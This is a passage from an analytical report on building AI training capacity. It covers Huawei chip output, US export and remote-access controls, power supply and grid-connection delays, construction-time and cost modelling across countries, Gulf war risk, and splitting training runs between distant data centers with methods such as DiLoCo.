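One reason the newer chips look worse is that the 910C does not natively support 8-bit floating-point numbers, so Epoch AI's Huawei study rates it by its 16-bit speed relative to the H100's. If the Horinger figure uses the same ratio, the site is worth only about 40,000 H100e to a developer that trains in 8 bits, at 4.2 kW per H100e. The 950DT, which supports 8-bit training, would then be a modest improvement.

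Horinger could still train a model of Grok 4's size. Its 81,000 H100e would need about 180 days in 16-bit precision at 40% utilisation. Less mature software might reduce utilisation to 20%, and the run would then take almost a year, well past the practical limit of about nine months.

### How China can make up for weaker chips

Huawei compensates for slow chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 chips across 16 racks, and every chip can send data to the others at full rate. Each chip, a 910C, counts as about 0.8 H100e, so the system offers roughly 300 H100e, compared with 180 for one of NVIDIA's 72-GPU GB300 racks. The larger connected system helps with models whose parts must exchange data constantly, although it takes up 16 racks rather than one.

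The next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, connects 8,192 chips, or about 4,100 H100e. At that size Huawei can't give every pair of chips a full-speed link, so data passes through several layers of switches, and distant chips share connections that may be congested. Epoch AI considers large systems the area where Huawei competes best, but Huawei has not published the measurements needed to judge the Atlas 950.

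Extra electricity can also make up for inefficient chips. If Horinger matched Abilene's efficiency, it would need about 104 MW less IT power. At the US electricity price in Epoch AI's cost model, that extra power costs about $60 million a year, or 1% of the site's capital cost. A country with plenty of generating capacity, such as China, can supply that power. But extra electricity cannot make up for missing chips in the same way. Bloomberg reported in July 2026 on a gigawatt-scale site for Z.ai using Chinese chips. At Horinger's ratio, a gigawatt of IT power would take about 480,000 H100e, more than half of what Huawei makes this year.

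Developers have trained some large models on Chinese hardware. In 2025 Huawei's researchers reported training Pangu Ultra MoE, a model with 718 billion parameters, on about 6,000 Ascend chips at 30% utilisation. By comparison, DeepSeek-V3 reached about 33% on NVIDIA's H800s. Huawei's own engineers produced the Ascend result, and DeepSeek's failure with R2 suggests that other developers find the chips harder to use. The result still shows that Ascend chips can train a very large model, but a run of Grok 4's size would take about 30 times as many chips, even if each were a 910C, and no published result shows Huawei's software working at that scale.

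### Renting chips in other countries

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could avoid much of this difficulty by renting chips abroad. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that BIS had concluded in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that its rules did not cover access to computers over a network. A Chinese developer could therefore legally use thousands of Blackwell chips that it could not buy to train models in Malaysia.

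The November rule is meant to make the limits on remote access match the limits on shipping chips, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Data centers that already rent Chinese companies more than the permitted amount have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. BIS will judge each application separately, so some large rentals may continue. Systems that recommend products or videos are exempt, which makes the rule harder to enforce because the same GPUs can train a language model.

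Chinese companies can still rent chips below the limit. They could use 200 GB300s at each of many unconnected data centers to run experiments or serve users. The example training run would need 290 such sites, and linking them would make them subject to the rule. If BIS enforces the rule strictly, frontier-scale training abroad will depend on licences.

### Do the controls hold China back or speed up its own chip industry?

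Supporters of the controls say that computing power decides who leads in AI. John Moolenaar, who chairs the US House committee on competition with China, said in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that the November rule would help protect America's lead. The best evidence for this view is Huawei's dependence on foreign parts. Without stockpiled or smuggled HBM, Huawei could equip only 240,000 of this year's chips, totaling about 120,000 H100e, or 0.5% of NVIDIA's output. Controls on lithography also keep SMIC on an older process, which limits both the number of chips and the speed of each one.

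Opponents reply that each restriction gives China a stronger reason to build its own industry. Huawei's output rose from 800,000 chips in 2025 to an estimated 1.5 million in 2026. *Lithography War*, an article by the pseudonymous writer @lithos_graphein (2026), argues that Chinese fabs kept making advanced chips with the Western machines they could still buy, while Chinese toolmakers worked on replacements. Developers who have to use Huawei's Ascend chips also help the company find and fix faults in its software.

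The H200 sales were a partial test of whether relaxing the controls would slow this down. Beijing responded by limiting imports, even though Chinese companies wanted the chips. The 600,000 H200s reportedly held in Hong Kong equal about two-thirds of Huawei's output for the year. China's government seems willing to give up a lot of computing power now to protect the market for domestic chips, so further American sales would probably do little to weaken the policy. Opponents of the controls can answer that Beijing adopted the policy because earlier controls had shown it could not rely on American suppliers, and that one year of sales would not change that view.

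The same argument now concerns chipmaking machines. The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress, would stop ASML from selling China any immersion scanners, the older lithography machines that SMIC depends on. The Senate version, attached to the annual defence bill, would also end servicing of the scanners already in China, which @lithos_graphein estimates at about 350. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that the bill puts up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk.

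ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, says the bill would speed up China's development of competing machines, according to *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*. ASML expects about a fifth of this year's sales to come from China, so it has a financial interest in opposing the bill. *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026), published by People's Daily Online, also Chinese state media, reports that the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, has called the bill "extremely unwise". He objects to the United States deciding what a Dutch company may export.

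The two sides are partly talking about different periods. Until 2030, the evidence favours those who say the controls work. In Epoch AI's optimistic case, China's HBM capacity grows 18-fold from the end of 2026, but Huawei still makes only 12–18 million H100e in 2030, less than a fifth of NVIDIA's expected output in 2028. The 2030s are much harder to judge, because Chinese lithography machines and stacked processors could be in production by then, and the controls would have helped create demand for both.

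An estimate of what China could train in 2027 or 2028 can start from Huawei's output and its power needs at Horinger, but two political decisions could change the answer by more than the error in those figures. If Beijing released the H200s in Hong Kong, Chinese developers would gain enough computing power for four training runs the size of Grok 4's at once. If Congress ended the servicing of SMIC's machines, Huawei might not be able to make the chips Epoch AI forecast.

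## Finding electricity and estimating building time

A buyer with a licence and chips on order still needs a site with enough electricity. The example run's 58,000 GB300s need about 135 MW of IT power, and the whole site draws 160 to 190 MW at its peak. Getting that much power to a site often takes longer than constructing the building, and the largest sites need several times as much power.

### What a gigawatt site needs

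A 1 GW site draws as much electricity as about a million US homes, according to Epoch AI. It needs generators with spare output, high-voltage lines with spare capacity, and transformers to lower the voltage. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, reports that large transformers in North America now take more than two years to arrive on average, and up to five, compared with one year before the pandemic. In 2024, the median US power station project above 20 MW waited 30 months for approval to connect to the grid, then took another 35 months to reach commercial operation.

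The site also needs land, workers, cooling and backup power. Abilene covers 875 acres and had about 3,000 construction workers in July 2025, according to Epoch AI. Plans for one of Amazon's sites for Anthropic include 238 emergency diesel generators. Diesel can't be the main supply in the United States, because a site that emits more than 100 tons of pollutants a year needs a major air permit, and a gigawatt of diesel generators might emit that much in a few hours. Cooling towers evaporate water, while air-cooled chillers reuse most of it.

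### Comparing demand with national supply

Epoch AI expects AI data centers in the United States to need 20–30 GW by late 2027. The table compares 30 GW and 1 GW with average electricity generation elsewhere. The 30 GW shares come from Epoch AI, except those for India and the Gulf states, which are calculated from 2023 generation totals in Phillips-Robins and colleagues.

| Country or region | 30 GW | 1 GW |
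|---|---|---|
| China | 2.5% | 0.1% |
| United States | 5% | 0.2% |
| India | 14% | 0.5% |
| Japan | 25% | 0.8% |
| Gulf states | 33% | 1.1% |
| France | 50% | 1.7% |
| United Kingdom | 90% | 3% |

Epoch AI describes these figures as shares of generation capacity, but it calculated them from the electricity each country generated in 2024. American power stations could produce about 1,250 GW if they all ran at once, but they average about 490 GW. Average output is the better comparison for a load that runs day and night, though it doesn't show how much capacity is spare when demand peaks. Epoch AI puts peak demand at 19 GW in the Netherlands and 7 GW in New Zealand, so a 1 GW site would add 5% and 14% to those peaks.

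Every country in the table could therefore power one gigawatt site, but only China and the United States could easily power 30. Epoch AI and EPRI, the US electricity industry's research institute, forecast that a leading training run will need more than 4 GW by 2030, according to Modern Power Systems' *Huge growth in power needed for AI model training*. That is more than half of New Zealand's peak demand, so even a single run may strain a smaller country's national grid.

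National electricity supply doesn't help if the power lines to the site are at capacity. Phillips-Robins and colleagues collected waiting times for new data centers, mostly from the International Energy Agency. The waits are up to ten years in the Netherlands, up to seven in Germany and Northern Virginia, five to seven in Britain, three to five in Spain, and one to three in the United States as a whole.

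### The Carnegie model

To estimate the cost of such waits, Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled the same 100 MW data center in ten countries. In the model, a large technology company builds it on empty land with its own cash and fills it with GB200s, which it replaces every four years. The model adds up twelve years of income and costs, plus a resale value of eight times average yearly earnings before interest, tax and depreciation, and discounts the total at 6% a year after inflation. The chips initially earn $10 per GPU-hour, and customers pay for 70% of the available hours.

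In the United States the site is worth about $10 billion over its life. The next table shows what various setbacks take away.

| Change | Loss, $ million |
|---|---|
| 18-month delay | 877 |
| 12-month delay | 543 |
| Electricity at twice the price | 441 |
| 6-month delay | 353 |
| No state tax incentives | 338 |
| 20% tariff on servers, with buyers bearing 60% of it | 172 |
| On-site turbines at twice the price | 168 |
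| Hot climate instead of one like Finland's | 60 |

The time needed to get power to a site varies almost twofold between countries. The researchers expect a 100 MW site to take another year to reach full capacity. Planners should include that year because a training run needs most of the chips at once.

| Country | Months to first chips | Months to full capacity | Full capacity if approved in January 2027 |
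|---|---|---|---|
| UAE, before any war delay | 22 | 34 | November 2029 |
| United States | 24 | 36 | January 2030 |
| United Kingdom | 34 | 46 | November 2030 |
| South Korea | 40 | 52 | May 2031 |
| Germany | 42 | 54 | July 2031 |

Each figure is the average of two building times, one for a site that waits for a grid connection and one for a site that starts on its own gas generators. In the United States, the grid route takes 30 months and the gas route takes 18, so a planner who knows which route a project will take should use the time for that route instead of the 24-month average.

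The ranking by value largely follows the ranking by speed. The UAE comes first, 3.5% ahead of the United States, and Germany comes last. An extra year of building time would drop the United States to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India. If India built a year faster, it would rise from fifth to second.

### Why a year outweighs local prices

Chips and other IT equipment make up 70–80% of the capital cost and sell for similar prices everywhere, so a country can offer savings only on the rest. At Epoch AI's rates, the buildings, land and utility works for 100 MW of IT power cost about $1.2 billion. Building them for 20% less would save $240 million, which is less than half the modeled cost of a year's delay.

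The delay cost itself is mostly arithmetic. If every payment and receipt moves back by *T* years, a site worth *V* at discount rate *r* loses

$$V\left(1 - \frac{1}{(1+r)^T}\right)$$

With *V* at $10 billion and *r* at 6%, a one-year delay costs $566 million and an eighteen-month delay costs $837 million, close to the model's $543 million and $877 million. The remaining differences come partly from the model's yearly steps. A delay can push the purchase of the chips into the next year, which makes a 12-month delay look cheaper than two 6-month ones.

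The formula assumes that the owner also delays buying the chips. If the chips have already arrived, the loss is larger. At Epoch AI's rates, a year's capital charges on an idle 100 MW site are about $780 million.

### Where the model is weak

The cost of delay is a percentage of the site's value, so it falls when chips earn less. Phillips-Robins and colleagues find that 5% more revenue raises the site's value by 8.5%. If the same ratio applies when revenue falls, doubled electricity prices would cost as much as a year's delay at a starting price of about $8.90 per GPU-hour, down from $10. B200s rented for $9.52 in November 2026, close enough to $8.90 that a year's delay might not cost more than doubled electricity prices.

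Long contracts pay far less than that. The model's site initially earns about $24 million per megawatt-year, while Microsoft pays IREN $9.7 million. The comparison is a little unfair because rents in the model fall as the chips age, while Microsoft's figure is a five-year average. Still, a delay postpones less profit for an owner with a contract like IREN's, so that owner has more reason to care about the price of power.

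The model also assumes that chips earn the same revenue in every country. The researchers checked this against cloud prices for chips of the H100's generation and found most countries within a 10% band, with South Korea 23% higher. By their ratio, a 10% difference in revenue would change a site's value by 17%, several times the UAE's lead over the United States. This matters for a site that serves local users but much less for training, because the finished AI model is worth the same wherever it was trained.

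A site's size complicates the timetable more than the cost estimates. Most costs grow in proportion to capacity, so the dollar results scale up fairly well, and a year's delay to the example run's site would cost roughly $0.9–1.0 billion. Grid connections do not scale this way. For example, a 720 MW data center planned in Northumberland, in northern England, is expected to start in 2030 and reach full size only in 2036.

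The researchers have moderate-to-high confidence in their estimates of building time for the United States and less in those for other countries. The estimate for grid-connected sites in India relies mainly on two projects by one company, and the UAE estimate relies largely on the first phase of Stargate UAE, which was still under construction.

### How long real sites have taken

Epoch AI dates the start of construction from permits or from the first cleared land in satellite images. It assumes a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished, or later if the cooling and power equipment isn't there yet. Companies define "operational" differently, which can shift a date by months. Phillips-Robins and colleagues give construction times of both 13 and 16 months for Abilene's first phase.

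Epoch AI's capacity records show how quickly the best-placed sites then grow. Abilene had about 130,000 H100e in September 2025, nearly enough for the example run, and a million by November 2026, about 29 months after construction began. Colossus 2 had no capacity in February 2025 and 280,000 H100e in October. Meta's Hyperion is slower. Its records begin in December 2024, and Epoch AI expected no working chips there before December 2026.

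Epoch AI (2025) concluded that gigawatt-scale sites can take two years or less to build. Its database may understate typical building times because it favours the largest and most visible projects and excludes proposals that never get power. The American projects in the database averaged 13 months to first chips with on-site power and 25 months with grid power. Phillips-Robins and colleagues raised these figures to 18 and 30 months to allow for this bias, and because xAI ran turbines at the first Colossus before it had formal air permits, which few developers could count on doing.

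### Grid and permit limits in the United States

The American estimate assumes a friendly state such as Texas, but Texas became less friendly two months after the study came out. By August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott had paused new data center connections until ERCOT, the state's grid operator, audited the proposals. ERCOT aims to finish by 10 December, according to Utility Dive's *Trendline on Data Centers and the US Grid*. ERCOT's queue holds requests for about 474 GW, more than five times the grid's record demand. The audit also covers seventeen large loads, totalling 6.6 GW, that had passed every step except final approval to switch on.

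Many of the projects in that queue will never be built. Developers file speculative requests, or the same request in several places, and real projects wait behind them. When American Electric Power's Ohio utility began charging $10,000 to $100,000 to study a request, its forecast of large loads fell from 30 GW to 13 GW. Such fees should help developers with financed projects, since fewer speculative requests will be ahead of them.

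In June the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) also told six regional grid operators to justify or reform how they connect large users, though the orders change no rules by themselves (Foley & Lardner, *FERC Issues Six Tailored "Show Cause" Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*). The operators replied in November. PJM, which runs the grid in 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, DC, proposed to study new loads and new generators together in a single one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). That would shorten the paperwork, but developers would still have to wait for lines and transformers.

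Local refusal is harder to plan for. At least 81 American cities and counties have moratoria on data centers. Birmingham, Alabama, adopted a 180-day moratorium in March 2026 that exempted projects with existing permits, according to Data Center Frontier's *AI Infrastructure Brief* (2026). Under a policy Pennsylvania adopted in August, developers who commit to new power supplies and pay their grid costs get a faster state review, while others must get all their local permits before the state will review their applications.

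Governments elsewhere can also shorten the wait. France has identified four sites beside power stations that could connect almost immediately, and Britain hopes its AI Growth Zones will speed up connections by up to five years. A planner comparing countries should ask about particular sites, because national averages don't show the few places where a substation already has spare capacity.

### On-site gas

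The most common way to avoid the queue for a grid connection is to generate power on site, usually by burning natural gas. Abilene started this way, and Texas granted the permit for its ten turbines in 11 days. The first Colossus used about 460 MW of turbines.

Under a recent contract, the engineering company Babcock & Wilcox is building 1.2 GW of gas-fired generation for a supplier to the data center company Applied Digital for $2.4 billion, or $2 million per megawatt. At that price, a plant for a 100 MW site would cost $200 million. Opening a year earlier is worth $543 million in the Carnegie model, so the plant could pay for itself even if the owner scrapped it once the grid connection arrived. In practice the margin is smaller, because on-site power costs more to run and the owner needs spare generators to cover breakdowns.

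Equipment may be a bigger obstacle than money. Large turbines take two to three years or more to arrive, and the manufacturer GE Vernova says it has sold out through 2028. On-site power may therefore save no time for a developer who has not yet ordered one. Fuel cells arrive in three to four months but cost considerably more.

Gas plants also emit carbon dioxide and nitrogen oxides. One that Google is building for a Texas data center could emit more carbon dioxide each year than San Francisco. Solar panels with batteries avoid these emissions but take a lot of land, and one solar developer told the Carnegie researchers that land permits were the main obstacle. Most operators regard on-site gas as a temporary power source, and it becomes hard to run reliably at several gigawatts.

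### Batteries and flexible load

Grid operators build for the few hours of highest demand, so a site that can cut its power use in those hours can often connect sooner. The International Energy Agency estimates that the United States and the European Union could take on about 110 GW of new data centers if those data centers reduced their demand 1% of the time.

This arrangement suits training runs, which can stop and resume. Shutting down completely for 1% of the time would add one day to a 100-day run, and shutting down for 5% would add about five days. Partial power cuts would cause shorter delays. Utility Dive describes tests in which Emerald AI software reduced a British data center's power use by over a third in under a minute and cut an Oregon site's by 20%. Some of the tests used simulated emergencies, and a 96 MW site in Virginia is due to test the method at larger scale.

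The main dispute is over who controls when a data center's power is cut. Silicon Valley Power, a Californian utility, insists on controlling the breaker in return for a faster connection, but data center owners fear that a sudden cut would damage their hardware. Compulsory cuts have also faced legal obstacles. In October, FERC rejected most of PJM's plan to curtail large loads that lacked matching new generation. The commission found that the plan intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*).

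Grid operators also worry about data centers disconnecting without being asked. On 22 July 2026, a fault on one power line in Northern Virginia caused about 3.8 GW of data center load, nearly 4% of PJM's total demand, to drop off the grid. Texas now requires large computing sites to stay connected through such disturbances.

Batteries can help with both problems, and would add about 4% to the cost of an AI site at $38 million per megawatt of IT power. That figure uses an estimate from the Texas Blockchain Council, which represents cryptocurrency companies and opposed the rule. The council said batteries cost more than $1.6 million per megawatt and would be too expensive for most operators, which may be true for cryptocurrency miners. At $1.6 million per megawatt, batteries for a 100 MW AI site would cost $160 million, while opening three months earlier is worth $178 million in the Carnegie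 model. The council's estimate does not state how many hours the batteries would last, so a planner needs a quotation for the duration the utility requires.

### War risk in the Gulf

The Carnegie ranking puts the UAE first but does not account for the war between the United States and Iran. In March 2026, Iran struck two Amazon data centers in the UAE and damaged a third in Bahrain, and Iran's military has threatened Stargate UAE. The fighting also disrupted ports that receive building materials.

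Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled a short war and a prolonged one.

| | Short war | Prolonged war |
|---|---|---|
| Construction delay | 6 months | 12 months |
| Rise in non-IT building costs | 10% | 20% |
| War insurance, share of capital cost per year | 0.5% | 1% |
| UAE site's value compared with a US site | −1.7% | −7.8% |
| UAE's rank among ten countries | not stated | 6th |

The insurance assumptions look low. One cited estimate put war cover in the Gulf at $5 million for every $100 million insured, nineteen times the earlier price. If that is a yearly rate, full cover for a $3.8 billion site would cost $190 million a year, and three years of cover would cost more than a year's delay. Spending 1% of capital cost at that rate would insure only a fifth of the site. Insurers have also lowered the amounts they will cover, so some owners may be unable to buy full protection at any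 price.

Neither scenario includes the destruction of the site. An operator can keep copies of a half-trained model in another country and resume the run there, but only if it has enough chips outside the destroyed site. Replacing tens of thousands of chips during a shortage could take longer than repairing the building. The UAE's 3.5% advantage is worth about $350 million on a 100 MW site, and in peacetime a site there takes two months less to build than one in the United States. A developer that can get power in Texas or Finland loses little by building there instead, while one facing a seven-year queue in Germany has a stronger reason to accept the risk in the UAE.

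## Deciding whether one run can be split between sites

A developer who can't get 160 to 190 MW for the example run in one place may be able to get half of that at each of two sites. Two sites linked by dedicated fibre can probably train one model with little loss of speed, and a 1,000 km cable adds about 1% to the cost. The largest published run over ordinary internet connections used about a thousandth of Grok 4's training compute.

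### Why training normally stays on one campus

In each training step, the chips process a batch of text and calculate the gradient, a list of how much to adjust each parameter. They usually share the work through data parallelism. Each group of chips holds a full copy of the model, processes part of the batch, and averages its gradient with those of the other groups before any copy changes. If one group is late, the rest must wait, as Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* explains.

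Fast links within a campus keep the waits short. GPUs in Microsoft's Fairwater data centers exchange data at 800 gigabits per second (Gbps), according to Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025). Developers also place different layers of the model on different chips, or divide a single layer among several, and these chips must exchange data many times per step. According to *PowerScale* (2026), splitting layers between sites is inefficient and fragile over an ordinary long-distance network. Data parallelism needs only one round of exchange per step, so it is the usual way to join sites.

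### How fast the link must be

Two sites that average their gradients each send the equivalent of one full gradient per step. The bandwidth they need in each direction is

$$B = \frac{P \times b}{f \times t - \ell}$$

Here *P* is the number of parameters, *b* the bits per adjustment, *t* the step length, *f* the fraction of that time the chips may spend waiting, and *ℓ* a signal's round-trip time. For a mixture of experts, *P* includes all parameters, because counting only the active ones, as in the formula for training compute, would make the link far too small.

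Light travels about 200 km through fibre in a millisecond, so *ℓ* is 10 milliseconds for sites 1,000 km apart. The table assumes this distance, 16-bit adjustments and waits of 5%. Speeds are in terabits per second (Tbps).

| Total parameters | 1-second steps | 5-second steps | 20-second steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 billion | 29 | 4.8 | 1.2 |
| 671 billion (DeepSeek-V3) | 270 | 45 | 11 |
| 2 trillion | 800 | 133 | 32 |
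| 72 trillion | 29,000 | 4,800 | 1,200 |

Dedicated fibre can carry the traffic between sites. One pair of fibres with standard equipment carries about 51 Tbps, so a 2-trillion-parameter model with 5-second steps needs three pairs. Sending the model's gradient once over a 10 Gbps business internet connection would take 53 minutes.

The table overstates the bandwidth needed because chips can start sending the first part of the gradient while they calculate the rest. If the exchange overlapped perfectly with a 5-second step, the 2-trillion-parameter model would need only 6.4 Tbps.

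Longer steps also reduce the bandwidth a run needs. A developer can lengthen a step by enlarging the batch, but beyond a certain size extra text in a batch adds little. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* puts that limit at about 1.1 billion tokens for a future run on 2,000 trillion tokens. Such a run would take 1.8 million steps, which over 100 days works out to 4.8 seconds per step.

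### How far apart the sites can be

Estimates differ sharply on how much distance slows training. Epoch AI finds that a signal takes 24 milliseconds to travel round a 4,800 km network, or 0.5% of a 4.8-second training step. Papavasileiou, Prabhakar and colleagues simulated GPT-3 training on 8,192 H100s divided between two data centers in *Modeling the Impact of Fiber Latency on Compute-Communication Overlap* (2026). Training took about 26 times as long with the sites 1,000 km apart as with them 0.3 km apart. Doubling the link speed in a smaller simulation barely helped, and they recommend distances of 10 to 100 km.

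The estimates differ mainly in how often the chips wait for a signal. Epoch AI counts the delay once per step, while the simulation synchronises the model layer by layer. GPT-3 has 96 layers, so a 10-millisecond wait after each would add about a second to every step. That would severely slow a run with very short steps but lengthen a 5-second step by only about a fifth, and sending the gradient in fewer, larger pieces would reduce the delay further. The researchers work for Corning, which makes optical fibre, and found that a faster type of fibre would cut the slowdown from 26-fold to 17-fold. Shorter distances between sites are still preferable because they leave more room for inefficient software.

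### Synchronous training over dedicated fibre

In synchronous training, every site loads the same model and takes a share of each batch in proportion to its computing power. Each site calculates a local gradient, and the sites then pass their gradients round a ring of fibre, adding them up until every site has the total. All the sites then make the same update and start the next step. The calculation is the same as on a single campus, so the model should be just as good, and the only loss is the time spent waiting.

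Google has used this approach at or near frontier scale. SemiAnalysis reports that Google trained Gemini 1 Ultra across several data centers, though according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare*, the number of sites and the distances between them are unclear. Epoch AI suspects that Google trained Gemini 2.5 in two to four neighbouring buildings, possibly on one campus. In a 2025 test, NVIDIA trained a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 km apart.

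Microsoft has built the best-known long-distance link, between its Fairwater campuses in Wisconsin and Atlanta, which are roughly 700 miles (1,100 km) apart, according to GeekWire. Microsoft chose a second location because of land and power, and connected the sites with a dedicated network that combines new fibre with cables it already owned. Its announcement doesn't name any model trained across both campuses or give an efficiency figure.

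The example run would not need that link. Epoch AI estimates that the Atlanta campus alone has 769,000 H100e, more than five times what the run requires. The largest run of December 2026 would need 1.4 million H100e if the trend in training compute held, so linked campuses are mainly useful for runs of that size or larger.

Epoch AI also estimated the cost of a much bigger network, for a 10 GW run split among 23 sites beside American gas power stations. Each site would use 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity, and together they could train a 72-trillion-parameter model with 100 times Grok 4's compute. Links of 6,000 Tbps would add at most five days to a 100-day run. The fibre and switches would cost $410 million, compared with about $240 billion for the buildings and racks. A real network with spare routes might cost more than $410 million. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, told the publication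 Transformer that Microsoft had signed fibre deals worth more than $10 billion, although those connect many more data centers.

At Epoch AI's price of $53,000 per kilometre for burying cable, a 1,000 km link for the example run would cost $53 million, or 1% of the cost of the $5.1 billion site. Since a year's delay costs almost $1 billion, the cable pays for itself if splitting the run brings the opening forward by three weeks. Permits for a new route could take longer than three weeks, so it makes sense to look for existing fibre first.

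### Low-communication training

Researchers at Google DeepMind introduced DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication) in 2023 for sites with slower links. It works as follows:

1. Every site starts with the same parameters, *θ*.
2. Each site trains alone on its own share of the data for *H* steps, ending with slightly different parameters, *θₘ*.
3. The sites send their changes to be averaged over all *M* sites:

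$$\Delta = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(\theta - \theta_m)$$

4. An optimiser updates the shared model using this average and some of the direction of earlier updates.
5. Every site receives the new model and starts again.

Exchanging data once every *H* steps reduces total traffic by a factor of *H*. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that the researchers who introduced this method went as long as 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality.

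Later versions also remove most of the waiting. Streaming DiLoCo sends the model in fragments while training continues, and can shorten each number sent to 4 bits. In Decoupled DiLoCo, a coordinating program merges updates from whichever sites are ready, and a site that has failed can catch up later. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) simulated training a 5-billion-parameter model across eight data centers with 1-second steps. To keep the chips computing 95% of the time, ordinary data parallelism needed 198 Gbps of bandwidth and Decoupled DiLoCo needed 0.84 Gbps. Scaling these results to a 2-trillion-parameter model with two sites and 5-second steps suggests that ordinary data parallelism would need about 9 Tbps and Decoupled DiLoCo about 40 Gbps.

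*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google also used the method to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions, over links of 2 to 5 Gbps, more than 20 times faster than with conventional methods. The conventional method had no extra bandwidth in that test, and Douillard and colleagues call the comparison somewhat contrived. Their better evidence is that each step took about as long as when all the chips were in one data center.

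### What low communication costs in quality

When sites train separately, their copies of the model drift apart, so merging them can give a worse model for the same compute. Epoch AI calculates from results in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) that going from one site to eight is like losing a third of the training compute. If the penalty grows by the same factor each time the number of sites doubles, two sites need 14% more compute than one. On the example run, that would add about $0.7 billion, 13 times the price of the 1,000 km cable. A developer with billions to spend on chips would therefore do better to buy the cable than to have the sites train separately.

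The penalty may disappear in longer runs. Douillard and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model with eight separate groups of chips. After 26 billion tokens, its average score on text benchmarks was 54.4%, compared with 55.1% for ordinary training. After 1.3 trillion tokens, it scored 64.9%, compared with 64.5%. But the largest run in their quality tests took about 3 × 10²² FLOP, roughly 1/17,000 of Grok 4's compute, so the result may not hold for a frontier run.

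Reinforcement learning is easier to divide because sites can generate attempts using a copy of the model that is a few steps out of date, then send the results to a central site that updates the model. The company Prime Intellect trained the 32-billion-parameter INTELLECT-2 this way, with more than 800 machines taking part, according to Epoch AI. As reinforcement learning takes a larger share of training, more of a frontier run could move away from the main campus.

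### The largest demonstrations

The next table compares the main published examples. "Speed kept" means speed relative to a single site for the Google test and the share of time spent computing for the two internet runs.

| Run | Parameters | Sites | Distance | Link | Speed kept | Training compute, FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | – | 2–4 buildings (estimate) | Nearby | Dedicated | – | 5 × 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁶ (estimate) |
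| NVIDIA test, 2025 | 340 billion | 2 | 1,000 km | – | – | – |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 2026 | 12 billion | 4 regions | Across the US | 2–5 Gbps | About 100% | – |
| INTELLECT-1, 2024 | 10 billion | Up to 14 | Internet | – | 82% | 6 × 10²² |
| Covenant-72B, 2026 | 72 billion | About 20 | Internet | 0.5 Gbps reported | 94.5% | 4.8 × 10²³ |

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes its model's training as the largest run over the internet. Anyone with at least eight B200 GPUs could join. About 20 participants at a time alternated between training for 20 minutes and exchanging heavily compressed updates for 70 seconds. The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model trained on nearly twice as much text.

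The reported link speed of 0.5 Gbps does not fit the other figures. At Lidin and colleagues' compression settings, each update is about 16 gigabits, so downloading the other participants' updates at that speed would take eight to ten minutes. The figures agree if the limit applied to each GPU, which would give each participant about 4 Gbps. Anyone copying the set-up should plan for the higher speed.

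Epoch AI found in December 2025 that training compute for runs over the internet had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. At those rates, internet runs would catch up with frontier runs in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that volunteers and small companies can gather enough chips to do so this decade. Covenant-72B supports that doubt, because its compute falls within the range of the earlier runs Epoch AI had counted.

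China has claimed 98% efficiency for a test network linking 40 cities. That is plausible over dedicated fibre, because Epoch AI's 23-site design loses at most 5%. But a small model with long steps could reach 98% on a link far too slow for a frontier run. The claim is of little use in an estimate without the model's size, the number of chips and the single-site speed used as the baseline.

### Whether splitting helps countries without a gigawatt site

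The reason to split a run is that local grids limit how much power one site can get. A country may have several substations with 40 or 50 MW to spare and none with 190 MW. Utilities often prefer smaller customers in different areas, because they lose less if one goes bankrupt. Epoch AI notes that American connection requests above 200 MW take more than 55 months. Four medium-sized sites could therefore open years before a single large site.

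However, splitting a run does not reduce the number of chips, the capital or the export licences it needs. A run ten times the size of the example would still cost around $51 billion if ten sites shared it. Splitting also requires more permits and staff, and adds links that can fail.

The companies that already own the largest campuses may gain the most from splitting runs, because they can join several gigawatt sites into a cluster that no smaller country could match. They may not need to do so soon, since in late 2025 Epoch AI expected single-site training to remain the norm for two years. It estimated that the largest run would then need about 2.5 million H100 equivalents, and the biggest planned Fairwater campus would hold twice that.

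Splitting a run therefore helps a country that has money and chips but a congested grid, such as the Netherlands or Germany. It helps much less if the country lacks money. Pooling chips that different institutions already own is harder still, because the owners have separate firewalls and incompatible software (*Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge*, 2026). Governments that want to train one model across several national sites, as the EU's plans might allow, would need to agree on a single operator and matching systems before ordering the hardware.

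## Projecting the requirement to the year a site opens

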